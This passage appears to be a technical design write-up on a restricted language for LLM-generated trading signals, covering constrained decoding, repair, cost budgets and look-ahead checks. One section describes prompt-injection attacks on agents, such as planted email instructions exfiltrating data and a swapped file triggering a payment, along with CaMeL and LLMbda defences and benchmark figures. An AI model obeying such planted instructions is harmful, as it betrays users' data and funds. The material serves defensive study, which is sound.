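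In one of these programs, the model called a function, `isPalindrome`, that it defined further down, but the engine did not support calls to functions defined later in the text. Under constrained decoding, the model had already written `is` and could only complete it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

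The price language can avoid this problem because its grammar is small enough to cover completely. Biagiola and colleagues tested a complete grammar on TOML, a format for configuration files. The share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion. For a newer model with 80 billion, it stayed at 62.5% because that model made almost no syntax errors even without the grammar.

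They then removed one harmless option from the grammar, the space before an equals sign. The 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, while removing comments from the grammar made no difference. The same mistake would be easy to make with the price language, because neither version of its grammar includes spaces. A mask that followed either version literally would forbid the space after a comma, which most models usually write. The mask has to permit spaces and line breaks wherever the parser does.

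Both results support letting the model write freely first, running the checker, and using a mask only when a program fails. Large models may rarely need the mask once the prompt describes the language, though this may not hold for the price language, which is unfamiliar to them, unlike TOML. Masking also requires access to the model's probabilities, which may be unavailable. In 2025, Mündler and colleagues noted that commercial services returned only the chosen tokens, although some could enforce a JSON structure, which is an option for the JSON form of the price language.

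### Why constrained output still needs the checker

Constrained decoding makes programs more likely to follow the grammar, but the checker must still examine every program the price tool receives. The decoder often runs on another company's servers, where the host cannot confirm that the mask was on or used the current grammar. Programs also come from other sources, such as an analyst's edit or a file of saved signals.

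A working decoder can still return a broken program if it reaches its time or token limit, since the text may stop partway, for example at `divide(mean(`. In Biagiola and colleagues' TypeScript tests, Qwen2.5 32B hit one of these limits in 3.5% of its constrained HumanEval attempts at the lowest randomness setting. Apart from such cases, 0.69% of constrained programs were still invalid.

A mask may also enforce fewer rules than the language has. The complete TOML grammar could not prevent a file from defining the same key twice, and duplicate keys accounted for 66 of the 102 invalid files that Qwen2.5 32B produced under it. The price language's typed grammar likewise leaves size limits to the checker. Because the checker examines everything again, an error in the completion engine loses some good programs but does not endanger the host. The engine therefore does not need to be part of the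 trusted code.

### Repairing a rejected program

When CosmosAlpha's validator rejects an expression, the system sends the model the whole expression, the errors, and the permitted fields, operations, signatures and windows. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to correct only the reported errors and to preserve the signal's design. The system allows at most two repair attempts.

The rule guards against a common kind of bad repair, in which the model replaces a complicated broken program with a simple valid one. However, it is only an instruction, and the validator has no way to tell whether the model obeyed, because it checks the language and not the meaning. The price tool can enforce part of the rule itself. Suppose the model returns this program, with the first `mean` argument in the wrong place:

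```
divide(mean(5, returns(close)), std(returns(close), 20))
```

The checker reports the error's position, so the host can find the call that contains it. A repair may rearrange the arguments of `mean`, but the rest of the program must stay the same. If the new version also changes 20 to 10, the host can reject it or show the analyst the difference.

Some programs, such as `median(close, 20)`, cannot be repaired without changing their meaning. CosmosAlpha's repair format allows only a new expression, so the model has to produce one even in these cases. The price tool should still allow the model to reply `unsupported` during repair.

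Mündler and colleagues also tested repair, giving each model 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's errors. After repair, 194 programs still didn't compile with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and 36 with Qwen2.5 32B. Applying type constraints during the repair reduced these numbers to 103 and 13. The programs were models' own failed attempts, which makes them a more realistic test than STELP's deliberately broken solutions. Many of the programs that compiled after repair were still wrong. Even with type constraints, Gemma 2 2B produced a correct solution for only 20.9% of the 292.

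Training the model is another option, but it can reward the wrong thing. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B with a reward of 1 for any program the completion engine accepted, whether or not it solved the problem, and 0 for any other. On HumanEval, the share of freely written programs that the engine accepted rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of Gemma's freely written programs that passed their tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

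### How much types add to a grammar

A search can also produce programs by making small changes to existing ones, without asking a model for each new program. Bai and Bian (2026), in *QBX*, measured how many such changes produce a working program. QBX is a compiler for trading strategies with a registry of 95 operations. The registry includes averages and other calculations on prices, as well as rules for limiting risk, sizing trades and placing orders, so one program can describe a whole strategy.

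Bai and Bian compared three ways of editing programs: as plain text, under a grammar, and under QBX's types and other compiler checks. They ran each search on Chinese share prices for 300 iterations from each of ten random seeds. A proposal counted as valid if the software could compute its values.

| Search | Valid proposals | Different valid signals per run | Iterations to find 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
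| Free strings | 26.8% | 7 | Never reached |
| Grammar | 36.4% | 38 | About 140 |
| Types and other compiler checks | 97.7% | 205 | About 20 |

The grammar added 9.6 percentage points and the other checks added 61.3. The remaining 2.3% passed every check but failed on the data, for example because too many values were missing. Mündler and colleagues, working with a very different language, also found that types matter far more than syntax.

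These percentages describe mutations made by a search program, so they do not predict how often a language model's first attempt will be valid. The 97.7% is also largely a result of QBX's design, because the typed search compiled each altered program and proposed only those that passed. The string search had no such filter, so its invalid programs counted as proposals. The filter is worth having because it is fast. QBX took about 57 microseconds to alter a program, check it and look for duplicates, compared with 1.45 seconds for a typical call to a language model.

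### The cost in variety

A collection of signals is useful only if its members add different information. Bai and Bian built collections from typed search alone and from a language model's proposals alone, with the same limit on model calls, and then combined the two methods. For each collection, they measured the correlation between its daily ranking of shares and the ranking of those shares' returns over the next 20 days. The collection's score is the average of these daily correlations divided by their standard deviation, so consistent predictions score higher.

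| Calls to the model | Typed search alone | Model proposals alone | Gain from combining, over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.316 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.283 | 0.321 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.038 |

Typed search scored lowest at every budget, probably because its programs lacked variety. Bai and Bian's measure of effective breadth, which is roughly the number of independent signals in a collection, was 1.00 to 1.93 for typed search and 4.65 to 9.38 for the model's proposals. Small changes to one program tend to keep its main idea, whereas a model can start from a different idea each time. The combination scored best at 20 and 40 calls, but its gain at 10 was within the noise.

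Bai and Bian call this study exploratory because it used only three random seeds. It also covers one market and ignores trading costs. The prompt asked the model for signals that predict the next day's return, but the score used 20 days, which may have put the model at a disadvantage. The narrowness may come partly from the changes that QBX's search can make. If so, allowing more kinds of changes would help without loosening the language.

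Two other signal generators that Bai and Bian reimplemented show why validity and variety need to be measured separately. Each produced 1,000 expressions. Their version of Hubble was 99.9% valid but produced only 250 different signals. Their version of AlphaAgent was only 67% valid but produced 754 different signals, 507 of which could be scored, so it supplied about twice as many usable signals as Hubble. Bai and Bian tested only one set of expressions from each generator and did not check their versions against the official code, so these figures can't be used to rank the original systems.

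Comparing programs only by their text overstates their variety. In the price language, `lag(lag(close, 1), 2)` and `lag(close, 3)` look different but always give the same result. QBX standardised the form of programs before counting the different ones, but 27.9% of those it counted and could compare still produced the same values as another program. A search should therefore compare the values of the programs' signals on past data as well as the programs' text.

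CosmosAlpha chooses which signals to develop further partly by how much each differs, in structure and in values, from the best ones found so far. Removing this criterion lowered all seven of Wang and colleagues' performance measures. Even so, one of its searches seems to have stayed close to a single idea. It began with two signals from the model and ended with a leading group of 44. Of these, 34 use the volume-weighted average price (the average price of the day's trades, weighted by their size), and 30 compare it directly with the closing price.

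For the price tool, the evidence favours using the model for new starting points and typed search for variations on them. The host can also limit how many similar signals it keeps. When Bai and Bian penalised signals from crowded groups, the average correlation within the selected collection fell from 0.740 to 0.253. However, the penalty closed at most 36% of the gap between the signals they selected and the best they could have picked in hindsight.

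## Running the program without side effects and within a budget

Every accepted program reaches the evaluator as a typed tree, whether it came from a language model or a search. The evaluator has one case for each of the tree's three kinds of node. In the pseudocode below, the fixed table IMPLEMENTATIONS maps each of the five operations to its trusted function.

```
run(program, prices):
    columns = read-only copies of close and volume
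    result = evaluate(program, columns)
    return a plain list of numbers copied from result

evaluate(node, columns):
    if node is a Field:     return columns[node.name]
    if node is a Number:    return node.value
    if node is a Call:
        arguments = evaluate(each argument, columns)
        result = IMPLEMENTATIONS[node.name](arguments)
        if result is not a Series as long as the columns:
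            stop with an internal error
        return result
    stop with an internal error
```

The host calls `run` once for each share. The two columns are the program's whole environment, meaning the names it can use and their values. Because the language has no assignment, the environment stays the same throughout a run. It contains only numbers, so the program cannot access the price table, the database connection or the scoring code.

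Without the copies, even the shortest program, `close`, could lead to corrupted data. `evaluate` returns the same column it received, so if `run` returned that column and the host sorted it in place, the next program would get the prices in the wrong order. Marking the input as read-only would not be enough, because NumPy can make a read-only view of an array while other code can still write to the same memory, and those writes change the values in the view. Two columns of 2,500 days take up 40 kilobytes, so copying them takes almost no time or memory.

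### What purity makes possible

A pure program's result depends only on its inputs, so an analyst can rerun last month's signal on last month's data and get the same ranking, and a developer can reproduce a fault from the program and the data alone.

The host can also save and reuse results. The running example, `divide(mean(returns(close), 5), std(returns(close), 20))`, contains `returns(close)` twice, and a search may compute it for thousands of candidates when computing it once per share would be enough. Each saved result needs a key that identifies the part of the program, the version of the data and the version of the operations. If the key leaves out the version of the data, the tool will keep ranking shares by prices that the supplier has since corrected.

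Programs can also run in parallel, because none of them changes anything that another one reads. Starlark, a Python dialect for configuring software, allows this even though its programs can change lists. According to Google's *Starlark in Go*, the interpreter freezes a file's top-level values and everything reachable from them when the file finishes running, and any later attempt to change one is an error. Bazel, the build tool that Starlark comes from, can therefore load many files at once without locks.

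Parallel work can still change the last digits of a result, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. The price tool avoids this by giving each worker whole shares, so no average is split between two workers. A new version of a numerical library may also add numbers in a different order, which is a reason to record library versions with saved results.

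Purity is easy to lose when someone adds an operation or changes how the host supplies data.

| What breaks purity | How it could get into the price tool | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | An operation that counts the days between a price and today | Pass the date in as an input |
| Random numbers | An operation that breaks ties at random | Break ties by a fixed rule, or pass in the random seed |
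| Inputs that change | A data feed corrects a price during a run | Copy the data before the run starts |
| Callbacks (host functions that an operation calls) | An operation reports its progress, and the report updates a shared counter | Let the host measure progress from outside |
| Host objects that run code when touched | A column that fetches its prices from the database on first use | Convert every column to a plain array first |

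Host objects are the hardest of these to notice. Safex is a JavaScript library for evaluating expressions that cannot assign, loop or call any function the developer has not listed. Its page on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, warns that even these expressions can run other code, because reading a property of a JavaScript object may call a function. Converting an object to text or a number can call one too, so even an addition may run host code. Python has the same problem, since every class can define what `/` does. Before a run, the price tool should check that each column is exactly a plain numeric array, and refuse anything that merely behaves like one.

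### Termination and cost

No program can run forever in the price language, or in Anvil, whose loops are bounded. But a program can still take far too long to finish. Four nested loops of 10,000 iterations each take 10^16 steps, or nearly four months at a billion steps a second.

The expression `9**(9**9)` has no loop, but its result has about 370 million digits, because the inner power is 387,420,489 and 9 is then raised to that power. An evaluator that counted each operation as one step would count only two steps here, so the budget must also account for the size of the values.

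Asteval refuses exponents above 10,000, but it can check this only during the run, after calculating the exponent. Limiting exponents alone doesn't stop the base from growing, since the base may itself be the result of an earlier power. Capping the size of every intermediate value prevents this, provided the evaluator works out the size before allocating memory. For a power, the number of digits is at most the exponent times the number of digits in the base. Text and lists need the same cap, because doubling a single character of text thirty times produces about a billion characters.

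In the price language, the types already cap the size of values. Every Series is as long as the input columns, and the check in `evaluate` catches any operation that breaks this rule. A Count never grows during a run because no operation returns one. The designers would need an explicit cap if they added text, lists or an operation that joins two Series end to end.

### Pricing a program before it runs

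The node count limits the work only if every operation is fast for all arguments, and `mean` is slow for a long window. A better estimate counts the values each call has to process. The counts below are in element operations per stock-day, meaning one stock on one trading day. They assume naive windows, in which the evaluator goes through all n values again for each day.

| Node | Element operations per stock-day |
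|---|---|
| Field or Count | 0 |
| `returns`, `lag`, `divide` | 1 |
| `mean` or `std` over n days | n |

The cost of a program is the sum over its nodes. For the running example:

```
divide                  1
├── mean over 5 days    5
│   └── returns         1
└── std over 20 days   20
    └── returns         1
total                  28
```

Five hundred shares over 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, make 1.25 million stock-days, so the program performs 35 million element operations. Compiled code should finish in well under a second, though an ordinary Python loop might need several seconds. `mean(close, 1000)` has only three nodes, compared with nine in the running example, but it takes 1.25 billion operations, about 36 times as many.

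A step budget of one billion element operations allows 800 per stock-day for data of this size. `divide(close, mean(close, 250))` costs 251 and passes. The thousand-day average does not, and the host can return an error that tells the model by how much it has to shorten the window:

```
{"error": "too_expensive", "cost": 1000, "limit": 800}
```

The units are rough. A standard deviation takes more arithmetic than an average of the same length, so a builder should time each operation and adjust its units accordingly. The estimator also has to handle very large numbers, because a program of 500 characters can contain a Count with hundreds of digits. If the host language stores whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, multiplying by such a Count can wrap round to a small result, giving a low estimate to a program that needs an enormous amount of computation. Rejecting any Count larger than the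 length of the price history, before the estimator multiplies anything, prevents this.

Averages can take far fewer steps than the table shows. An operation can keep a running total, adding each new value and subtracting the one that leaves the window, which takes two steps a day for a window of any length. However, running totals accumulate rounding errors, which make division by a near-zero standard deviation more likely. A single missing value also spoils every later total unless the code handles it separately. At 35 million operations, recomputing each window in full fits the budget and is easier to get right.

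The host can calculate in advance how much computation a program will need only because every window length appears in the program's text and the data cannot make a node run twice. A language whose loops depend on the data needs an evaluator that counts steps as the program runs and stops it when the budget runs out.

### A process limit for errors in the estimate

The estimate will sometimes be wrong, for example after someone rewrites an operation and forgets to update its charge. A timer inside the same Python process may not help. Asteval's developers point out that a long calculation, such as a huge power, runs in C code and blocks other threads until it returns. They conclude that the only reliable limit comes from the operating system, using a second process that can monitor and kill the first. Limits on time and memory fit naturally on the isolated worker described earlier.

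Under a time limit, the same program may finish on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. A step budget avoids this problem, so it should normally be the check that rejects programs that need too much computation. The time limit on the process can then be a backup, set to perhaps ten times what the slowest permitted program needs. If a program ever reaches that limit, the cost table probably has an error, and a developer should look into it. The host can safely rerun the rest of the interrupted batch because the programs are pure.

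Neither limit applies to the search as a whole. Ten thousand candidates that each use their full budget perform 10^13 element operations, so the search also needs a total budget.

### How CEL and Starlark limit computation

Developers who want to use an existing language instead of writing their own often consider the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Google designed for short conditions inside larger systems. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The condition `object.spec.replicas <= 5` prevents anyone from accidentally configuring more than five copies of a service. CEL and Starlark both guarantee that programs terminate, but their specifications treat resource use very differently.

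| | CEL | Starlark (Go version) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Macros that apply an expression to each item of a list or map | Loops over finite sequences |
| Recursion | Programs cannot define functions | An error, unless the application switches it on |
| Whole numbers | 64 bits | Any size |
| Changing data | Impossible | Possible until the interpreter freezes the data |
| Functions that the host adds | Must have no observable side effects | May have side effects on the host |
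| Cost | The specification says how time and memory grow for each construct | The rules above ensure an end but set no useful limit |

CEL's language definition specifies how much computation expressions require because one of the language's main uses is running untrusted expressions. By default, an operation takes time proportional to the size of its inputs. Some operations take longer, such as searching for one piece of text in another, which takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. A program that uses only operations with the default running time takes time proportional to its own length multiplied by the total size of its inputs.

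CEL evaluates simple conditions in linear time, but the specification makes clear that this is not true of nested macros. The `all` macro tests a condition on every item of a list, and the condition may contain another `all`. If each list has two items, each level of nesting doubles the work, and twenty levels take about a million tests. The specification suggests that applications limit the nesting of macros or turn them off. Google's project page says that CEL "evaluates in linear time", and a builder who relies on that claim and leaves macros on has no effective limit on running time.

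Starlark allows four nested loops of 10,000 iterations each, and its integers have no size limit, so a program can compute a number with 370 million digits. An application that runs untrusted Starlark therefore has to set its own limits on steps and memory. Applications can also add sequence types whose length is unknown in advance. If such a sequence were infinite, a loop over it would never end, and Starlark programs would no longer be guaranteed to terminate.

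The price tool could use CEL and add its five operations as extension functions. It would gain a mature parser and type checker, but most of the computation would happen in the five functions, and CEL relies on the application to know how much computation its own functions use, so the builders would still need the pricing table above. Starlark makes more sense when programs need their own loops and functions, as build configurations do.

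### Programs that have to act

Suppose an analyst wants a message whenever a share's signal rises above 0.4. If the language had an operation for sending messages, it would no longer be pure. Rerunning the program would send the message again, reusing a saved result would send nothing, and a search that runs programs many times could send thousands of messages.

The program can return a description of the action instead, as plain data:

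```
{"action": "notify", "recipient": "requester", "share": "XYZ", "value": 0.42}
```

Trusted code then decides whether to perform the action. It checks that `notify` is on its list and replaces `requester` with the signed-in analyst's address, so the program cannot choose another recipient. It refuses if it has already sent, say, ten messages that day. It also gives each action an identifier so that a retry after a crash does not send a second copy.

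For this request, the model can write just the formula in the price language instead of the description, while the analyst enters the threshold in an ordinary form and the host does the rest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers that recommends this kind of restriction more generally. An agent that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks is less useful, but an attacker who plants instructions can also do less with it.

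In other tasks, such as reading a message and then answering it, the program needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. The program can return one action at a time, and the host can perform it and supply the result as an input to the next run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) treats calls to a language model similarly. It presents the LLMbda calculus, a small language for writing agents. The interpreter receives the model's replies through one of its arguments and works within a step budget, so it is pure even though the replies vary. A developer can replay an old run exactly by supplying the same replies.

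### When a permitted action receives planted data

If trusted code checks only the name of an action, an attacker can still misuse the actions it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a planted instruction can cause the program to send confidential data out in an ordinary-looking message. The check allows this because sending email is a permitted action and there is no rule about where the email's contents may come from.

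CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps track of that. TechSpot describes its design, which divides the work between two language models and an interpreter:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a reduced version of Python. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns values from it, such as a date or an account number. It cannot use any tools.
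3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before a sensitive action, the interpreter checks the sources of the values involved, and it can block the action or ask the user.

An instruction planted in an email never reaches the planning model. The second model may follow it, but can only return a wrong value, which the interpreter still treats as coming from an email.

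LLMbda tracks values with labels. In the simplest version, a value can be labelled U (untrusted), S (secret), both or neither, and the result of an operation carries all the labels of its inputs. Each sensitive tool has a set of accepted labels, so a payment tool, for example, can reject an account number labelled U.

Labels would be simple to add to the price language. If the designers add a field, `holdings`, for the number of shares the firm owns and label it S, then `divide(volume, holdings)` is secret too, and trusted code will not put it in a message to a client. A result must stay secret even where the secret value seems to cancel out. `divide(holdings, holdings)` is 1 on most days but missing on any day when the firm owned no shares, so a client could use it to tell when the firm had sold out. Since the language has no conditions, a program's label depends only on the fields it uses,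 and the checker can work it out before the program runs.

Conditions make tracking harder, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL handles them. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a program changes it because of a secret. But it keeps the old label if the secret causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, even though the unchanged value then reveals something about the secret. The researchers also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could remove the value's label. LLMbda's only changeable state is its conversation with the model, and the interpreter stops a run if code that depends on a secret tries to add to a conversation that lacks the S label.

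A stopped run still reveals a little information, because an observer may learn that a secret caused the stop. This matters more in CaMeL, which retries failed programs in a loop outside the tracked interpreter, so each attempt could reveal a little more. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

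Garby and colleagues proved that LLMbda's labels account for every influence on a result except what an observer can learn from whether the run finishes. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the proof. The proof covers programs that a model generates during a run, but it depends on developers labelling each data source correctly and putting checks on each sensitive tool. CaMeL has no comparable proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty of producing one to CaMeL's Python subset, whose exceptions and run-time types make programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

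Some tasks need untrusted data in a trusted place. LLMbda has an explicit operation, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted, and a reviewer can find every use of it in the program. Endorsing a value is fairly safe when it has only a few possibilities. If the second model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses the category, text planted in the email can change which of the eight the model picks but cannot add anything else.

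### What tracking costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Each task has nine attacks, and they ran everything three times. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2, leaving out some of CaMeL's runs under attack that did not finish.

| Agent | Tasks completed, without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
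| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

With its checks turned on, CaMeL failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. With a second model, MiMo-v2.5, the number completed fell from 34 to 18. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. But Garby and colleagues cite other researchers who saw a similar fall on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Those researchers' own system completed 15 of 21 tasks before they enabled its policies and 8 afterward, and CaMeL completed 7.

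Without the checks, CaMeL let through only 5 of 622 completed attacks across both models, so most of the protection came from separating planning from reading. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the program for the user's task would never contain the action that the attacker needed. However, these were standard attacks from a benchmark, and an attacker who had studied CaMeL might succeed more often. The remaining risk may well justify losing some tasks to the checks when a tool makes bank transfers, but probably not when it drafts summaries.

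Randori's higher score is not directly comparable with CaMeL's, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its programs endorse data. Without `endorse`, Randori completed 26 tasks instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly showed that the details came from an untrusted file, but the user had asked for a payment based on that file. A policy can refuse all such payments, allow them all, or ask the user to confirm each one.

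## Keeping programs from reading future data

A program can pass every check described so far and still be worthless. Suppose a program scores each share by its return on the following day. It reads only the price column, changes nothing, finishes quickly and returns the same numbers every time. In a backtest (a trial run on past prices), it picks the best shares every day, but it can't do this in live trading because the next day's price does not exist yet.

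Look-ahead is the error of computing a value for day t using information that was not available on day t. Security measures do not prevent it, because the program reads only data that the host gave it. The host passes in the whole price history to compute a signal for every day at once, so tomorrow's price is in the same column as today's. The same error can occur in forecasts of electricity demand or hospital admissions. Searching for high-scoring programs makes the problem worse, because the search keeps programs that read future data, which score far better than programs that don't.

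### Why a separate test period does not help

Developers usually guard against lucky signals by splitting the data by date. They choose signals on the earlier part, the training period, and judge them on the later part, the test period. A pattern that arose by chance in 2018 will probably not recur in 2023, so it will probably fail the test. But a program that reads the next day's price does so throughout both periods, so it scores equally well in both and the test seems to confirm it.

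Bai and Bian planted look-ahead in six signals. A train/test split exposed none of them, while their QBX compiler rejected all six without loading any market data. Six is a small sample, but the split would fail for the same reason on any program that reads a fixed distance ahead. A split is still useful for other reasons, and many systems don't document one. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems built on language models and found that 50 reported a chronological split.

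Even a leak of a few minutes can determine whether a backtest shows a profit or a loss. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys American shares for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and bets on a fall after a bad one. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears beside the closing price from 16:00. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched this way and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 when Wang matched headlines by the minute of publication and traded from the next opening price. The 178 headlines that came out after the close accounted for most of the difference.

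### Operations that can only look back

The price language's signatures prevent the simplest kind of look-ahead. `lag` takes only a positive Count, windows end on the current day, and the other operations don't use later values. No operation reads a row after the current day, so no combination of operations does either.

In Python, a checker has to look for each way of reading future data. *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (Pan, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) presents SEADS, a system in which language models write signals as Python code. Before a signal runs, SEADS searches its syntax tree for seven kinds of construct.

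| SEADS rejects | In the price language |
|---|---|
| Reading a column of returns that the signal should predict | No such field exists |
| Running text as code, or looking up attributes by name | Programs have no text values and no attributes |
| Shifting a column by a negative number | The grammar has no minus sign |
| Windows centered on the current day | Every window ends on the current day |
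| Ranking values across dates | Programs cannot rank; the host ranks each day separately |
| Statistics over a share's full history | No operation uses the full history |
| Statistics over the whole table, and some running totals | A program sees one share at a time, through fixed windows |

The shift rule, as Pan and colleagues list it, checks for a negative number written out in the code, so it may miss one that the program calculates. They acknowledge that the seven rules may reject safe formulas. SEADS also has a language model review each formula. The model once rejected a formula because of a shift that was not in the code, and it now has to quote the exact text it flags.

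*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, traced where 3,897 candidate programs got their data. The first pass flagged 627 for reading values that might not be known when the market opened. Of these, 417 used the previous day's values throughout. The other 210 read the day's closing price when deciding whether a share could be traded. The tracing cannot follow data that a program reaches under a second name or through a calculated memory address, so the benchmark treats a clean result as necessary but not sufficient. The price language allows neither kind of access, and its checker doesn't need to trace data.

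The scoring code must also prevent look-ahead. A signal that uses the closing price for day t is ready only after the market has closed, so the host must not simulate a purchase at that price. Wang's benchmark buys at the next day's open. If the price tool simulated a purchase at the same close, every program would benefit from look-ahead, however strict the language.

### When a value becomes known

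A program can use future data even if it never reads a later row, because a value may be dated before the day people learn it. Suppose the designers add a field, `earnings`, which gives a company's earnings per share for the most recently ended quarter. The company publishes the figure 40 days after the quarter ends. For simplicity, every column has one row per calendar day, with Friday's closing price repeated over the weekend, so `lag(x, 40)` goes back 40 calendar days.

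The `earnings` column holds the first-quarter figure from 31 March, when the quarter ends, but the company does not publish that figure until 10 May. On 30 April, `lag(earnings, 30)` returns the value for 31 March, which investors cannot see for another ten days. `lag(earnings, 40)` returns the value for 21 March, which is the previous quarter's figure, published in February.

The checker can detect the difference if each field has an availability offset, the number of days after its own date on which a value becomes known. It is 0 for `close` and `volume` and 40 for `earnings`. QBX calculates an offset for every part of a program, and the price language can use the same rules:

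| Part of the program | Offset |
|---|---|
| A field | The number that the designers declared |
| A Count | None, since it does not depend on a date |
| `lag(x, p)` | The offset of x, minus p |
| `returns(x)`, `mean(x, n)`, `std(x, n)` | The offset of x |
| `divide(x, y)` | The larger of the two offsets |

The checker works out offsets from the bottom of the tree up, in the same pass as the types, and rejects any program whose final offset is above zero.

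```
divide(lag(earnings, 40), close)

divide             max(0, 0) = 0     accept
├── lag by 40      40 - 40 = 0
│   └── earnings   40
└── close          0

divide(lag(earnings, 30), close)

divide             max(10, 0) = 10   reject
├── lag by 30      40 - 30 = 10
│   └── earnings   40
└── close          0
```

The error can include the offset, 10, which is how much longer the model has to make the lag. A division takes the larger of its two offsets, so old data can't compensate for unpublished data. In `divide(earnings, lag(close, 40))`, the offsets are 40 and −40, so the result's offset is 40.

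Bai and Bian apply the limit to every node of a program. Read literally, their rule would reject `earnings` itself, before the lag has any effect. The price language needs to test only the final offset, provided the host uses only the final column. A forecast for next week that came out today has an offset of −7, so a QBX program may shift it forward by seven days. The price language does not permit this shift, and its designers would date the forecast by its publication.

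When each row is a trading day, as is usual, a lag of 40 rows goes back eight weeks, or 56 calendar days. An offset of 40 would still be safe, but the signal would use each earnings figure about 16 days later than necessary.

### What the offsets prove

Bai and Bian prove that an accepted program uses only information available at the time if every declared offset is at least as long as the true delay and no operation reads later data than its rule assumes.

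The argument goes up the tree one node at a time, showing that if a node has offset k, its value for day t depends only on information available by day t + k. For fields, this is the first condition. If x has offset k, then `lag(x, p)` takes its value for day t from day t − p, and that value was known by day t − p + k, as the rule for `lag` requires. The last value in a window is the one for day t, so a window adds no delay. A ratio is known as soon as the later of its two inputs is known. So if the offset at the top of the tree is zero or less, the result for day t was available by day t.

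Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, proves a similar result for a larger language, with operations that combine data sources, convert daily data to monthly data or retrieve documents. He borrows the term non-interference from computer security, where it means that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. Here the secret inputs are everything that becomes known after day t, and the public output is the decision made on day t. His checker takes time proportional to the length of the program.

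Fonseca also proves that no checker can decide for every program whether it reads future data if the data can determine when a value becomes available, as when companies publish early after a good quarter. The price language avoids this problem because its offsets are fixed numbers. Programs in Fonseca's language can also put a new date on a value, but his checker uses the date when the underlying data became known, so relabelling cannot hide a leak. However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that multiplies an unpublished figure by zero.

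In a further test by Bai and Bian, QBX rejected all ten programs designed to evade its rules about time and accepted all three legitimate ones. They then examined 17 existing collections of formulas. Of 1,151 formulas taken straight from language models, 2 read future data, a rate of 0.17% with a margin of error from 0.02% to 0.63%. The rates for public signal-finding programs were similar, at 0.10% to 0.20%. One public formula seems to contain the square of the next period's return, inside a term that combines volume and volatility. At the 0.17% rate, a search that generated 10,000 candidates would produce about 17 that read future data, and these would probably rank near the top.

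QBX admitted 23,342 programs, and none of them broke the rules on offsets. This is nearly true by definition, because the compiler rejects any program that breaks them, and it doesn't show whether the declared offsets were right. Bai and Bian acknowledge this and list what they take on trust, including publication times, later revisions and the choice of companies. Their share prices include adjustments for later events, and their more recent data use today's lists of index members. Both can carry future information into a field even when its declared offset is zero.

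### Deleting the future and comparing

The proof's second condition is that each operation reads no later data than its rule assumes. A developer can test this by running a program, deleting all the data after some day, running it again and comparing the results for the days that remain, which is called a prefix test. If a result changes, it depended on the deleted data.

Suppose a designer adds an operation that subtracts a column's average from each of its values, and gives it the same offset rule as `mean`. On the series 1, 2, 3, 10, it behaves like this:

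| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Result with all four days (average 4) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 6 |
| Result with day 4 deleted (average 2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | |

On day 3 the operation returns −1, but with only the data known at the time it would have returned 1. The designer gave the operation the wrong rule, so the offset check accepts programs that use it, but the prefix test exposes the error.

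The test also catches mistakes with array positions. In NumPy, a negative position counts back from the end of an array, so code that looks 200 rows back from row 50 reads a value near the end of the data. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) notes that code from language models is particularly prone to such errors. Its detector cuts artificial price histories at several points. Each cut moves the end of the array, which changes the value that the code wrongly reads.

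A single cut can miss a leak by coincidence. If the fourth value in the example were 2 instead of 10, the average would be 2 with or without it, and the operation would pass the test. Testing on several sets of random data makes this unlikely.

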